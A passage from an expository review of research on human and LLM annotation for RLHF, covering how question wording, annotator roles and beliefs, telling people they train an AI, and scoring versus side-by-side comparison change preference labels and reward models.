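Balagopalan and colleagues then trained classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on normative labels for new items. They used ResNet-50, a standard image model, for the photographs, and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. Classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often predicted a violation where people had found none.

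To cause the same loss of accuracy with normative training data, the researchers had to add 20% to 40% label noise or remove 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching the small model from descriptive to normative labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the descriptive labels and using a larger model raised it by 2.1%. The comment classifiers varied a good deal between training runs, so the evidence for images is firmer.

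Kern and colleagues found no advantage in training and testing on the same labelling form. But the labels in this experiment differed more, and nearly always in the same direction, which gives a classifier a consistent pattern to learn.

The test treats the normative labels as correct, so it can show which classifier better reproduces people's verdicts but not which verdicts are better. Someone who wants strict enforcement might prefer the descriptive labels and regard the normative labels' leniency as an error. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should establish the facts first or reach a verdict and then justify it. They note that juries usually return a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact. They advise anyone who releases a dataset to disclose the question its labelers were asked, and anyone who uses a model to enforce rules to at least test it on verdicts.

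Recent work on AI moderators has found similar patterns. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), models that process both images and text flagged too many posts when their prompts contained only bare descriptions of the labels. With more detailed policies, they flagged fewer posts and came closer to human annotators. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), LLM judges found a rule violated less often when they saw it within a full set of 57 rules than when they saw it alone. Both papers show that how much of the rules a model sees can change how strictly it applies them, though neither directly compares asking for facts with asking for a verdict, since the models were looking for violations throughout.

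### When the rule is "be harmless"

An annotator can at least check a dog against three listed features, but in preference data the standard is often a word such as "helpful" or "harmless". According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), the annotator must interpret the request, work out which principles apply, and decide which matters most if they conflict, all before choosing a response, and the dataset usually records only that choice.

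Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude "discretion", by analogy with judicial discretion. They measured it in two public datasets of paired responses: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with 2,354 test pairs, and PKU-SafeRLHF, with 16,422. Neither dataset came with a full list of principles, so the researchers used 21 from an earlier project, including "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". For each pair and principle, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which response followed the principle better, or whether neither did.

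Each pair of responses then falls into one of three groups. The principles are in consensus if at least one favours a response and none favours the other, in conflict if they favour different responses, and indifferent if none favours either. Conflict occurred in 15% to 20% of pairs. In one example of conflict, from HH-RLHF, a user with no work experience wants help inventing some for a job as a lawyer. One reply asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done the things it claims, and the other offers to help fix it. "Prioritize common good" favours the question and "be helpful" favours the offer. The annotator preferred the question.

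Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary when it goes against a consensus. Human annotators chose arbitrarily in 28.9% of the consensus pairs in HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the rate was 14.4% for general preferences, 14.0% for safety judgments and 20.0% for helpfulness judgments.

"Arbitrary" is too strong a word to apply to all of these choices. A single principle can set the consensus if the other 20 favor neither response, so an annotator's choice could be called arbitrary even if they had a good reason to override a minor principle. Nobody had asked the annotators to follow these 21 principles. GPT-4o's overall preferences went against the consensus in less than 1% of pairs, but Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that this reflects GPT-4o's use as the source of both. The method also splits a verdict into separate questions and combines the answers with a logical rule. The same procedure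 failed to reproduce people's verdicts in the experiment on dogs and meals, so some of the 28.9% may come from the difference between judging features and judging the whole.

To measure which principles annotators favoured when principles conflicted, Buyl and colleagues gave each one a weight. They used the logistic formula that turns preferences into reward-model scores, but compared principles instead of responses. In HH-RLHF, no principle won every conflict, but rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked low, as one would expect in data about avoiding harm.

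Buyl and colleagues also checked whether models had learned the same priorities. The reward models they trained ordered 14% to 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the annotators. Language models trained with those reward models differed on 44% to 71%, and were no closer to the annotators than before the training. However, the researchers measured the language models' priorities by asking them to compare responses, not by examining the responses they wrote. One of these models, Llama-3 8B, chose against the consensus in about two-thirds of the relevant HH-RLHF pairs, which is worse than chance, so it may just have been bad at the comparison task.

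### What the annotator is there to do

A developer could reduce annotators' discretion by writing more detailed rules, but whether it should depends on why it is asking other people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may exercise authority, which means that the developer has a reason to act on their decision because of whom they represent, even if the developer disagrees with it.

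| Role | Whose judgments to collect | A question that fits | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who decide as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | As noise; one majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know," is this output true? | As error; a majority label may be enough |
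| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | As information; keep the percentages |
| Exercising authority | A random, representative group of the public | Should the system be able to produce this output? | By a fair decision procedure, such as majority vote |

In the dog example, a landlord who wants to enforce the pet code as she understands it should ask people who have studied her past rulings whether the dog breaks the code. If she needs to know the dog's adult weight, she should ask a vet. If the tenants are entitled to decide which dogs may live in the building, she should ask a representative group of them whether to admit this dog, and accept the answer. Mechanical Turk workers have no special claim to any of these roles. Balagopalan and colleagues note that verdicts may vary between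 groups and cultures.

Coyne finds all three roles in published work, often mixed in ways that defeat their purpose. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, which is consistent with extending the designers' judgment. But they told annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard, so one annotator might have followed company policy and another their own conscience. Anthropic let its annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, hoping for the wisdom of the crowd, but also discussed hard cases with them on Slack, which could make their judgments less independent.

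A developer who recruits a representative panel for its authority and then removes members who disagree with the company no longer has a reason to consult it. Coyne also warns that developers could shift responsibility for a model's behaviour onto "the public" while keeping control of the result.

The authority role is the hardest to defend, since annotators work for the developer and no individual annotator has a right to decide for everyone else. Coyne answers that a representative group can have a standing to decide that its individual members lack, and that an organisation can bind itself to an outside decision, as a government does when it creates an independent agency. That answer works only if the developer really gives up the power to overrule the group.

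Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities, because no single role suits them all. Designers can settle a chatbot's tone, people with medical knowledge can check a dosage, and a sample of the community can say what is offensive. For political controversies, he favours giving a representative public group the authority to decide. Developers would still have to weigh the results against one another, and Coyne accepts that this raises the same question of who should decide. His argument is philosophical, and he calls for experiments to test how much an annotator's instructions change how they approach the task.

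## The question asked and the purpose stated

Any algorithm that learns from preferences needs an assumption about how people form them. If the assumption is wrong, the developer can replace it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead kept the assumption and changed how they elicited preferences, so that people's answers fitted it better. In one experiment they changed only the question, which partly provides the test of instructions that Coyne calls for.

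The participants compared short drives in a computer game, not chatbot responses. The researchers taught everyone the same scoring rules, so they could calculate which drive each assumption favoured, a calculation nobody can make for two poems.

### Partial return and regret

In the game, a delivery van moves on a grid. In a simplified version, each move costs 1 point, each coin gives 1 point, and reaching the goal gives 50 points and ends the game. Annotators see two paths that start from the same square and say which they prefer.

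Suppose the goal is six moves away. Path L turns aside, picks up a coin on each of its three moves, and ends nine moves from the goal. Path R goes three moves straight towards the goal and picks up nothing. There are no other coins on the way.

Most RLHF research assumes that people judge by partial return, which is the reward collected on the path itself. Path L collects three coins, which offset the penalty for its three moves, so its partial return is 0. Path R collects no coins and only incurs the penalty for its moves, so its partial return is −3, which makes L better by this standard.

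Regret is what a path loses compared with the best course:

regret = best total from the start − (partial return + best total still to come)

The best route from the start reaches the goal in six moves and earns 50 − 6 = 44 points. After path L, the van has 0 points and can still earn 50 − 9 = 41, so the regret is 3. After path R, it has −3 points and can still earn 50 − 3 = 47, for a total of 44 and a regret of 0, so R is better by this standard.

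Either partial return or regret can go into the logistic formula that turns scores into choice probabilities. The paths differ by 3 points on both measures, so about 95% of the time an annotator who judges by partial return should choose L and one who judges by regret should choose R. If an annotator chooses R because it is the sensible route, but the algorithm assumes partial return, the algorithm can attribute the choice only to rewards on the path. It may then learn that coins are bad or that driving straight ahead earns points.

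The two measures agree if both paths finish the game, because nothing is left to earn. Developers of language models usually treat a whole response as a single decision, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that this largely removes the difference between the measures. They expect the difference to matter more when models carry out long tasks. For instance, an annotator comparing two half-finished programs could judge what already works or how well each is progressing towards the finished product.

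### Three ways to change the answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions, each with a randomly assigned control group:

- **Showing the statistic.** The screen displayed each path's partial return or its regret. Nobody told the participants to use it.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two statistics, practised with feedback, and then labelled 50 pairs without seeing the numbers.
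- **Rewording the question.** The control group read "Which path do you prefer?" The version aimed at partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the version aimed at regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

To see whether an intervention worked, the researchers calculated how probable people's choices were under the intended model, using the true scoring rules. They then gave the choices, but not the rules, to a learning algorithm, which learned a reward and computed the best way to drive under it. The researchers scored this driving under the true rules, where 0 is random driving and 1 is perfect, and counted how often the score exceeded 0.9.

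| Intervention | Intended model | People (intervention / control) | Shift in answers towards the model | Driving under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic shown | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Statistic shown | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
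| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | None detected | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Small, not significant | Better |

Showing the statistic is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate it would already know the reward and would not need annotators.

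Training is practical, but it came close to telling people what to answer. Participants in the partial-return group learned that the better path was always the one with the higher "score so far", and were then asked which path had the highest score so far. Their choices show that people can follow such a rule, but don't show that they came to prefer what it favours. On a seven-point scale from "always disagreed" to "always agreed", their agreement with the rule averaged 4.2, while the group trained on regret averaged 6.3 for its own rule.

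Training people on partial return also made the learned reward worse, even though their answers fitted the assumed model better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write in their conclusion that all the training improved the learned reward, but their results contradict this. They attribute the worse reward to a known weakness of partial return. If the algorithm adds the same amount to the reward for every move, the difference between two three-move paths stays the same, so comparing such paths cannot show whether the amount is right. Yet the amount can change the best way to drive. If each move earned a point instead of costing one, the van would do best never to arrive. The researchers had included 72 pairs, out of 500, in which one path ended early, partly to prevent this problem.

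When trained participants played a new game, set in space with different rewards, only those trained on partial return still followed their model more closely than the control group did. The regret group reported more difficulty concentrating and less confidence in their calculations. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, and so is a lack of room for improvement, because the control group's answers already fitted regret well, and better than the partial-return group's answers fitted partial return.

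### How much the wording did

Rewording the question had a small effect, which was statistically significant only for the question about "immediate outcomes". Even that result is less secure than it looks, because the test treated each labelled pair as a separate observation, up to 450 per condition, when the labels came from only nine people. One or two participants who cared about coins could account for much of the shift.

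The nine had also passed a screening. The researchers discarded the data of 33 of the 60 people in the question experiment because they scored poorly on a test of the rules or preferred a path that ended in disaster to one that did not. Removing people who misunderstood the game makes sense, but the result then describes fewer than half of the participants.

The researchers judged the driving results by comparing curves, without significance tests. The curves came from splitting the same few people's answers in different ways. Training on regret improved driving in the new game without any detectable change in people's answers, so some of the other improvements might not be due to a better fit either.

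A follow-up experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the grid. A good decision could now end badly through bad luck, so the researchers needed to distinguish regret from a third statistic, the change in expected return. Regret measures only the quality of the decisions, while the change in expected return also includes luck. It is the return collected plus the return still expected at the end, minus the return expected at the start. If entering a tunnel was the right choice but the van comes out far from the goal, there is no regret, but the expected return has fallen.

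Ten people per condition answered one of three questions. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make them consider where the van ended up, including the effect of luck. It moved their answers slightly, but not significantly, towards the change in expected return. It also moved them significantly towards regret (p < 0.05), which the researchers had not intended. The question about better decision-making, which they had designed to move answers towards regret, had no significant effect. Because there were several comparisons, an unplanned result at p < 0.05 could be chance. If it is real, it shows that developers can change what annotators base their judgments on, but not in the way they intended.

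The researchers chose the wordings for the first question experiment by proposing candidates and voting on them. One rejected question was which path would be better if the task ended there, and this is almost a definition of partial return. The phrase "immediate outcomes" is vaguer, since an annotator could count being closer to the goal as an outcome. Testing several wordings on annotators might have identified one with a larger effect than the wording the researchers voted for.

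### A leading question or a clearer one

"Which path has better immediate outcomes?" favours the path with the higher partial return whenever partial return and regret rank the paths differently, although it is neutral in the sense that it names neither path and does not suggest that one is better. It gives someone comparing L and R a reason to choose L that "Which path do you prefer?" would not.

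Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't alter the person's underlying reward, only how the person uses it to answer. This is convincing in their game, where a coin is worth 1 point whichever question is asked, and the word "prefer" leaves unclear whether to count the coins or plan the route. Two people with identical values could answer differently because they understood the question differently. A more specific question removes that ambiguity, so the algorithm doesn't have to infer which interpretation each person used.

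The reply is weaker outside the game, where nobody gives annotators a table of points for tact, candour and brevity. If people construct their preferences while answering, as Slovic argued, they may have no settled reward before the question is asked. The experiments could not test this because the researchers supplied the reward.

The same answers can also be good data for one purpose and misleading for another. People trained on partial return gave useful information about the score so far, but their moderate agreement with the rule suggests that their choices poorly reflected what they would have preferred. Someone who later found those choices in a file labelled "human preferences" could not tell this from the label. The question is therefore clearer if the algorithm treats the answers as responses to that specific question, but leading if anyone presents them as people's general preferences.

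Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that even a developer with a perfect model of human preferences might want people to follow a different model, because it needs less data or simpler calculations. People would then have to adapt to the algorithm, and the worse driving after partial-return training shows that a closer fit between preferences and the model doesn't guarantee a better result. The control groups leaned towards regret without any intervention, which is an argument for changing the algorithm instead. The researchers also suggest asking both questions and keeping the answers separate. In a lottery, for example, partial return can show that winning is better than losing, and regret can show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

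### Telling people that they are training an AI

Annotators usually know what their answers are for, and Balagopalan and colleagues could not isolate the effect of that knowledge. Three researchers at Washington University in St. Louis came closer to isolating it by telling only some people that their choices would train an AI.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject offers of less than about 30% of the sum, although someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

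In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The experiment randomly assigned 110 participants to learn that their responses would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session. A picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them in every round. Nobody told them what the AI was supposed to learn. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

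The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $1 to $3 (p = 0.01). For offers of $4 to $6, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.58). The reported statistics imply a modest gap on unfair offers, a little over a third of a standard deviation. Whether the offer came from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

Participants in that experiment had a selfish reason to teach fairness, because they expected to bargain with the AI later. Therefore, in a second experiment, some people trained an AI that only others would bargain with. They too rejected more unfair offers, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation.

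Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported the same pattern across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the WashU news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. They also invited people back to play again, this time telling them that their responses would not train an AI. Those who had trained an AI before continued to reject more unfair offers, which Treiman and colleagues regard as a habit. So if researchers test the same people first with the purpose stated and then without it, the first round may carry over into the second and hide the difference.

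The team then reversed the AI's role. In the three experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals, either their own or other people's, in a later session. They rejected unfair offers, even though accepting low offers would earn them money at once and could teach the AI to accept low offers from them later. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train an AI. The rejections are evidence against a calculation of personal gain, but someone who had thought carefully and decided that an AI should not tolerate unfairness would make the same choice.

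Two features of the 2023 design limit what it can show about annotators. The sacrifice was tiny, because participants received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents, and only if that round was chosen. The webcam is a bigger problem, because only the training group saw it, and people may behave differently when they feel watched, whether or not an AI is learning from them. A third group shown the webcam with no mention of training would have separated the two explanations.

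Treiman and colleagues describe the changed choices as biases that people pass on to AI. That description is fair if an AI trained with RLHF is meant to predict how people ordinarily behave. If it is meant to behave as people think it should, the choices people make with training in mind may be better data. For example, an annotator who enjoys flattery might still mark down a flattering response because they don't want a chatbot to flatter everyone. That label would reflect their view of how chatbots should behave rather than their own taste. Developers can specify which they want in the instructions, for instance by asking annotators which response they would rather receive or which one the model should learn to give.

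### What annotators believe about the system

An annotator who knows that a system will learn from their answers may also consider what the system can learn. Regret doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if the system will do the best possible thing after the path, whatever happened on it.

In the full game, hitting a sheep with the van costs 50 points and ends the game. Suppose that path R, the direct route, leaves the van beside a sheep, and an annotator believes the van has a 10% chance of hitting it on the next move. The expected total for R is then about −3 + 0.9 × 47 − 0.1 × 50 = 34, compared with 41 for path L if the rest of L's route is safe. L is the better choice whenever the chance of a crash is above about 3%. Two annotators who agree about the value of every coin and every sheep will therefore choose different paths if only one of them trusts the van, with that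 annotator choosing R and the other choosing L.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, built this into a formula. They kept the logistic form of the regret model but replaced the best possible future behaviour with the behaviour the annotator expects. They then tested whether changing people's expectations would change their preferences.

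Participants compared 15 pairs of videos of legal driving in a simulator. In each pair, one car saved time but left less room for error, such as by overtaking a slow vehicle, and the other drove more cautiously. Everyone learned that their preferences would help improve a self-driving car, so the stated purpose was the same throughout. Before the comparisons, a random third of the participants watched the car drive well, another third watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest saw no video.

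The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 46 in each group, after removing those who failed attention or data-quality checks and then balancing the groups. They averaged each person's answers before running the test, which avoids treating one person's many answers as independent. People who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31. Without ties, this would mean that a randomly chosen person from the crash group leaned further towards caution than one from the other group about 66% of the time.

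The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, so the experiment cannot show whether the good driving reassured people, the crashes alarmed them, or both. Dandekar and colleagues also analyzed only the answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. They did this to exclude careless responses, but it may also have excluded people who were torn between speed and safety.

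The researchers attribute the shift to beliefs about the car. To support this, they asked participants straight after the videos which skills the car should learn, and had GPT-4 rate the comments for safety. Comments from the crash group received lower ratings. But anyone who had just watched a crash would probably mention it, and a crash can also make people care more about safety in general. Showing some participants a crash by a car they knew was unrelated to the one in training would help separate a lower opinion of the car in training from a greater fear of accidents.

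Dandekar and colleagues also examined what wrong beliefs cost. Under strong simplifying assumptions, including error-free labels and comparisons of single moves, they proved that the loss in the trained system's expected total reward is at most

δ / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the annotator's error about the value of one action in one situation, and γ is the weight of each later step relative to the step before it. If γ is 0.9, an error of 1 point can cause a loss of up to 10 points, because the system may repeat the mistake. The actual loss may be smaller.

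They then tested a system in a small grid with a goal and two cliffs, using simulated annotators and no human judgments. The system made a fixed share of its moves at random, and the annotators assumed a share that could be right or wrong. When half of the moves were random, the system averaged −7.36 with annotators who knew this and −8.45 with annotators who assumed no moves were random. When no moves were random, it scored 7.92 with annotators who assumed so and 3.47 with annotators who assumed half were random. The correct assumption gave the best score at three of the four levels of randomness. The exception was 10%, where the system scored 1.47 with the correct assumption and 3.11 when annotators assumed no moves were random.

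Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about a system's known limits and showing them examples of its current behaviour, updating the examples as training continues. They consider this manipulation if the examples are unrepresentative. A developer who showed only successes could win more approval for risky behaviour without asking any leading questions, and the labels would look like any others. For a language model, a comparable briefing might be a random sample of its recent work, including failures. Dandekar and colleagues leave open what would make a good demonstration outside driving.

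## Scores compared with side-by-side choices

Developers can ask annotators to score each response on its own or to choose between two responses shown together. An annotator with a settled opinion of both responses should rank them the same way in either format. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers ranked bets inconsistently when the question format changed, and annotators often do the same with chatbot responses. It is hard to tell how much of this inconsistency comes from the format and how much would appear whenever anyone judges two similar responses twice.

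### Scores and choices that disagreed

In *Peering Through Preferences*, an early test, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared the two methods with people and with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, using responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open language model. On Mechanical Turk, 13 people scored 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7, while 13 others saw the same responses as 500 pairs and chose the better one or "equal". GPT-3.5 did both tasks for 42,000 pairs. The researchers then turned each pair's scores into a verdict, with the higher score winning and equal scores counting as a tie.

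| Verdicts from scores and from choices | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

People's scores and side-by-side choices disagreed on 59.4% of pairs, and GPT-3.5's disagreed on 58%. Most of these pairs were tied in only one format, and reversals were much rarer. But even when both formats produced a winner, it was the same response only 66% of the time for people and 62% for GPT-3.5. Across all pairs, chance alone would have produced about 33% agreement for people and 38% for GPT-3.5, so the actual agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.11 for people and 0.06 for GPT-3.5.

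The format may not be responsible for most of this disagreement. Bansal and colleagues also checked how well one person's choices matched the majority choice of three others, giving half a point if only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%, compared with about 63% between people's scores and choices by the same measure, so changing the format made about as much difference as changing the person. The comparison is rough, because the verdicts in the table combine several people's judgments and should be steadier than one person's. GPT-3.5's ties may not mean that it judged the responses equal. It had no "equal" option when comparing, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever it changed its choice after they swapped the order of the responses.

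The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities in each format, but their examples are inconsistent. They write in the abstract that people gave denser responses higher scores but favoured accuracy when comparing. In an example in the main text, people comparing two responses preferred the denser one, while people scoring that response on its own marked it down for being dense.

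They also tried a third format, in which annotators saw both responses and scored each from 1 to 7. These scores led to a different verdict from the separate scores on 58% of 500 pairs. Seeing the other response may therefore matter as much as whether the annotator scores or chooses, although ordinary disagreement could again explain much of the difference.

### One pair, two training labels

An invented example shows how such a disagreement can affect a reward model. A user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Response A correctly says, in two short sentences, to blot the stain and rinse it in cold water. Response B is a friendly, well-organised list, but one step is to soak the jumper in hot water, which can shrink wool.

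An annotator who reads A alone finds it correct but brief and gives it 5 out of 7. When reading B alone, the annotator overlooks the hot water and gives it 6. When the two responses are side by side, the contradiction between "cold" and "hot" is hard to miss, and the annotator chooses A.

| Format | Annotator's answer | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | A gets 5, B gets 6 | Target of 0.67 for A and 0.83 for B |
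| Separate scores converted to a choice | B has the higher score | B beats A |
| Side-by-side choice | A is better | A beats B |

The targets in the first row are seven-point ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a 5 becomes (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A reward model trained on scores learns to predict these targets, whereas one trained on choices uses the logistic formula. If the model trained on choices currently scores B above A, the label "A beats B" produces a larger loss than "B beats A" would, so it changes the scores more, and in the opposite direction.

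Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices. Alpaca generated 64 responses to each of 553 new requests, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. People then judged the selected responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

When people chose side by side, Alpaca's responses won 33.9% of the time without selection, 39.2% when a reward model trained on scores selected them, and 45.1% when one trained on choices did. When people scored the responses separately, the model trained on scores improved the win rate by 5.0 points and the one trained on choices by 4.3. The apparent winner depended on the evaluation format, and the pattern was similar with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. However, the 0.7-point lead for the model trained on scores is well within sampling error for 553 requests. The human results are stronger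 evidence that the other model's 5.9-point lead can disappear when the format changes than that the ranking reversed.

### The same people using both formats

In that experiment, different people gave the scores and the choices. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), a paper from the CoMeDi workshop on annotation disagreement, reports a study in which the same 33 annotators used both formats. The annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data. They scored each response from 1 to 5 and, on a separate occasion, chose A, B or neither and said how much better their choice was. Two people judged each pair, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

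| Who and what was compared | Same verdict | Same verdict, or a tie on one side | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, both scoring | 54% | 86% | 0.38 |
| Two people, both choosing | 59% | 81% | 0.40 |
| One person, scoring and choosing | 60% | 88% | 0.50 |

For 12% of pairs, annotators picked opposite winners when scoring and when choosing side by side. Two different annotators using the same format picked opposite winners more often, for 14% of pairs when scoring and 19% when choosing.

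Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that choices were more reliable than scores, and the table supports this. They also suggest that the two formats may measure different things, partly because agreement across formats was weaker than agreement within them once they had removed the pairs on which annotators disagreed most. But removing those pairs is bound to raise agreement within each format, and on the full data, agreement across formats was slightly stronger than agreement within them.

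The annotators also tended to disagree about different pairs in each format. The amounts of disagreement in the two formats had a correlation of only 0.2, which Dsouza and Kovatchev take as a sign that the format determines which pairs are difficult. But with two judgments per pair, chance strongly affects which pairs people disagree about. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would also need to have people repeat the task in the same format, which neither this experiment nor Bansal and colleagues' did.

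### Reward models trained on matched data

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a study from NVIDIA, compared how well scores and side-by-side choices train reward models. Three to five annotators scored both responses in each pair on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose one as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not call them equally good. The researchers removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or showed no overall preference, which left 7,118 pairs.

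The side-by-side choices contained information that the scores didn't capture. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. A five-point scale can't record a small difference between two responses that both deserve a 3.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same base model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known better response. For the choices, they tried the usual loss and a version that also uses the strength of the preference:

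loss = −m × log P(chosen response beats the other)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

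The 0.3-point difference between scores and weighted choices is too small to favour either format. Ignoring the strength of the choices lowered performance by 1.2 points, so reducing an annotator's answer to a binary label, as Lambert describes, had a larger effect than the format. Training on both kinds of data gave the best result, and a further adjustment to the model's weights raised it to 94.1.

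The experiment matched the data closely, but it did not test scores given in isolation. The correlation between the difference in helpfulness scores and the strength of the preference was 0.90. However, annotators saw both responses while scoring them and chose between them immediately afterwards, so they may have kept their choices consistent with their scores. Had they scored each response on a separate day, the labels might have differed more.

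### When comparing magnifies superficial differences

The same choice of format arises with LLM judges. Suppose a judge's impressions of two responses are 5.7 and 6.3 on a seven-point scale. If it must give whole numbers, both responses get 6 and a real difference is lost. Suppose instead that the responses are equally good, but a confident tone makes one seem 0.3 points better. If both again get 6, the tie is correct. A judge that compares the responses directly can detect the real difference in the first case, but it can also be swayed by the confident tone in the second.

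Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used two Llama and two Qwen models as judges to test whether style sways judgments more when responses are compared side by side or scored separately. They recorded which of two responses each judge preferred, then told another model to rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts or errors. The judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when comparing but only 9% when scoring.

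On an open question, a clearer or more polite response may be better, so not every switch was a mistake. A second test avoided this problem by telling the judges to consider only whether a response followed three formatting rules that a program could check. When both responses followed all the rules, scoring produced a tie in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. Comparing the responses side by side produced a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though the judges could answer "tie".

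A judge that gave every response the same score would also resist superficial changes, but it would be useless. Tripathi and colleagues therefore made the rule-breaking response more assertive and checked whether the two larger judges still ranked it lower. The judges' accuracy fell sharply when they compared responses side by side, particularly if the assertive response broke only one or two rules, but stayed about the same when they scored responses.

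In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found that whether scores or side-by-side choices work better depends on the pairs being judged. They tested LLM judges on 319 misleading pairs, in which one response looks good but doesn't follow the instruction, and on 1,131 human judgments of ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, a set of questions for evaluating chatbots. They also proposed PREPAIR, a combined method in which the judge writes an assessment of each response without seeing the other, then uses both assessments to choose between them. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label.

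| Judge | Misleading: scoring | Misleading: comparing | Misleading: PREPAIR | Ordinary: scoring | Ordinary: comparing | Ordinary: PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

All four judges did better on misleading pairs when they scored answers and better on ordinary pairs when they compared them. The advantage of scoring on misleading pairs shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 for GPT-4o, so it may be even smaller for newer models.

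The results for ordinary pairs may understate the accuracy of scoring. On the misleading pairs, Jeong and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, which produces fractional scores and few ties. On the ordinary pairs, they used the score the judge gave. Some of the scoring errors on those pairs could be ties that fractional scores would have broken.

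Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts from comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the weaknesses of the worse response but chose it anyway. PREPAIR was designed for this problem. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the same kind of assessments with both responses in view, it reached just 68.7% on misleading pairs, so PREPAIR's advantage does not come only from writing more.

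### When scoring loses real differences

Scoring fails when a judge uses only a few points on the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that some gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to responses GPT-4 had rejected, which left little room to score better responses higher.

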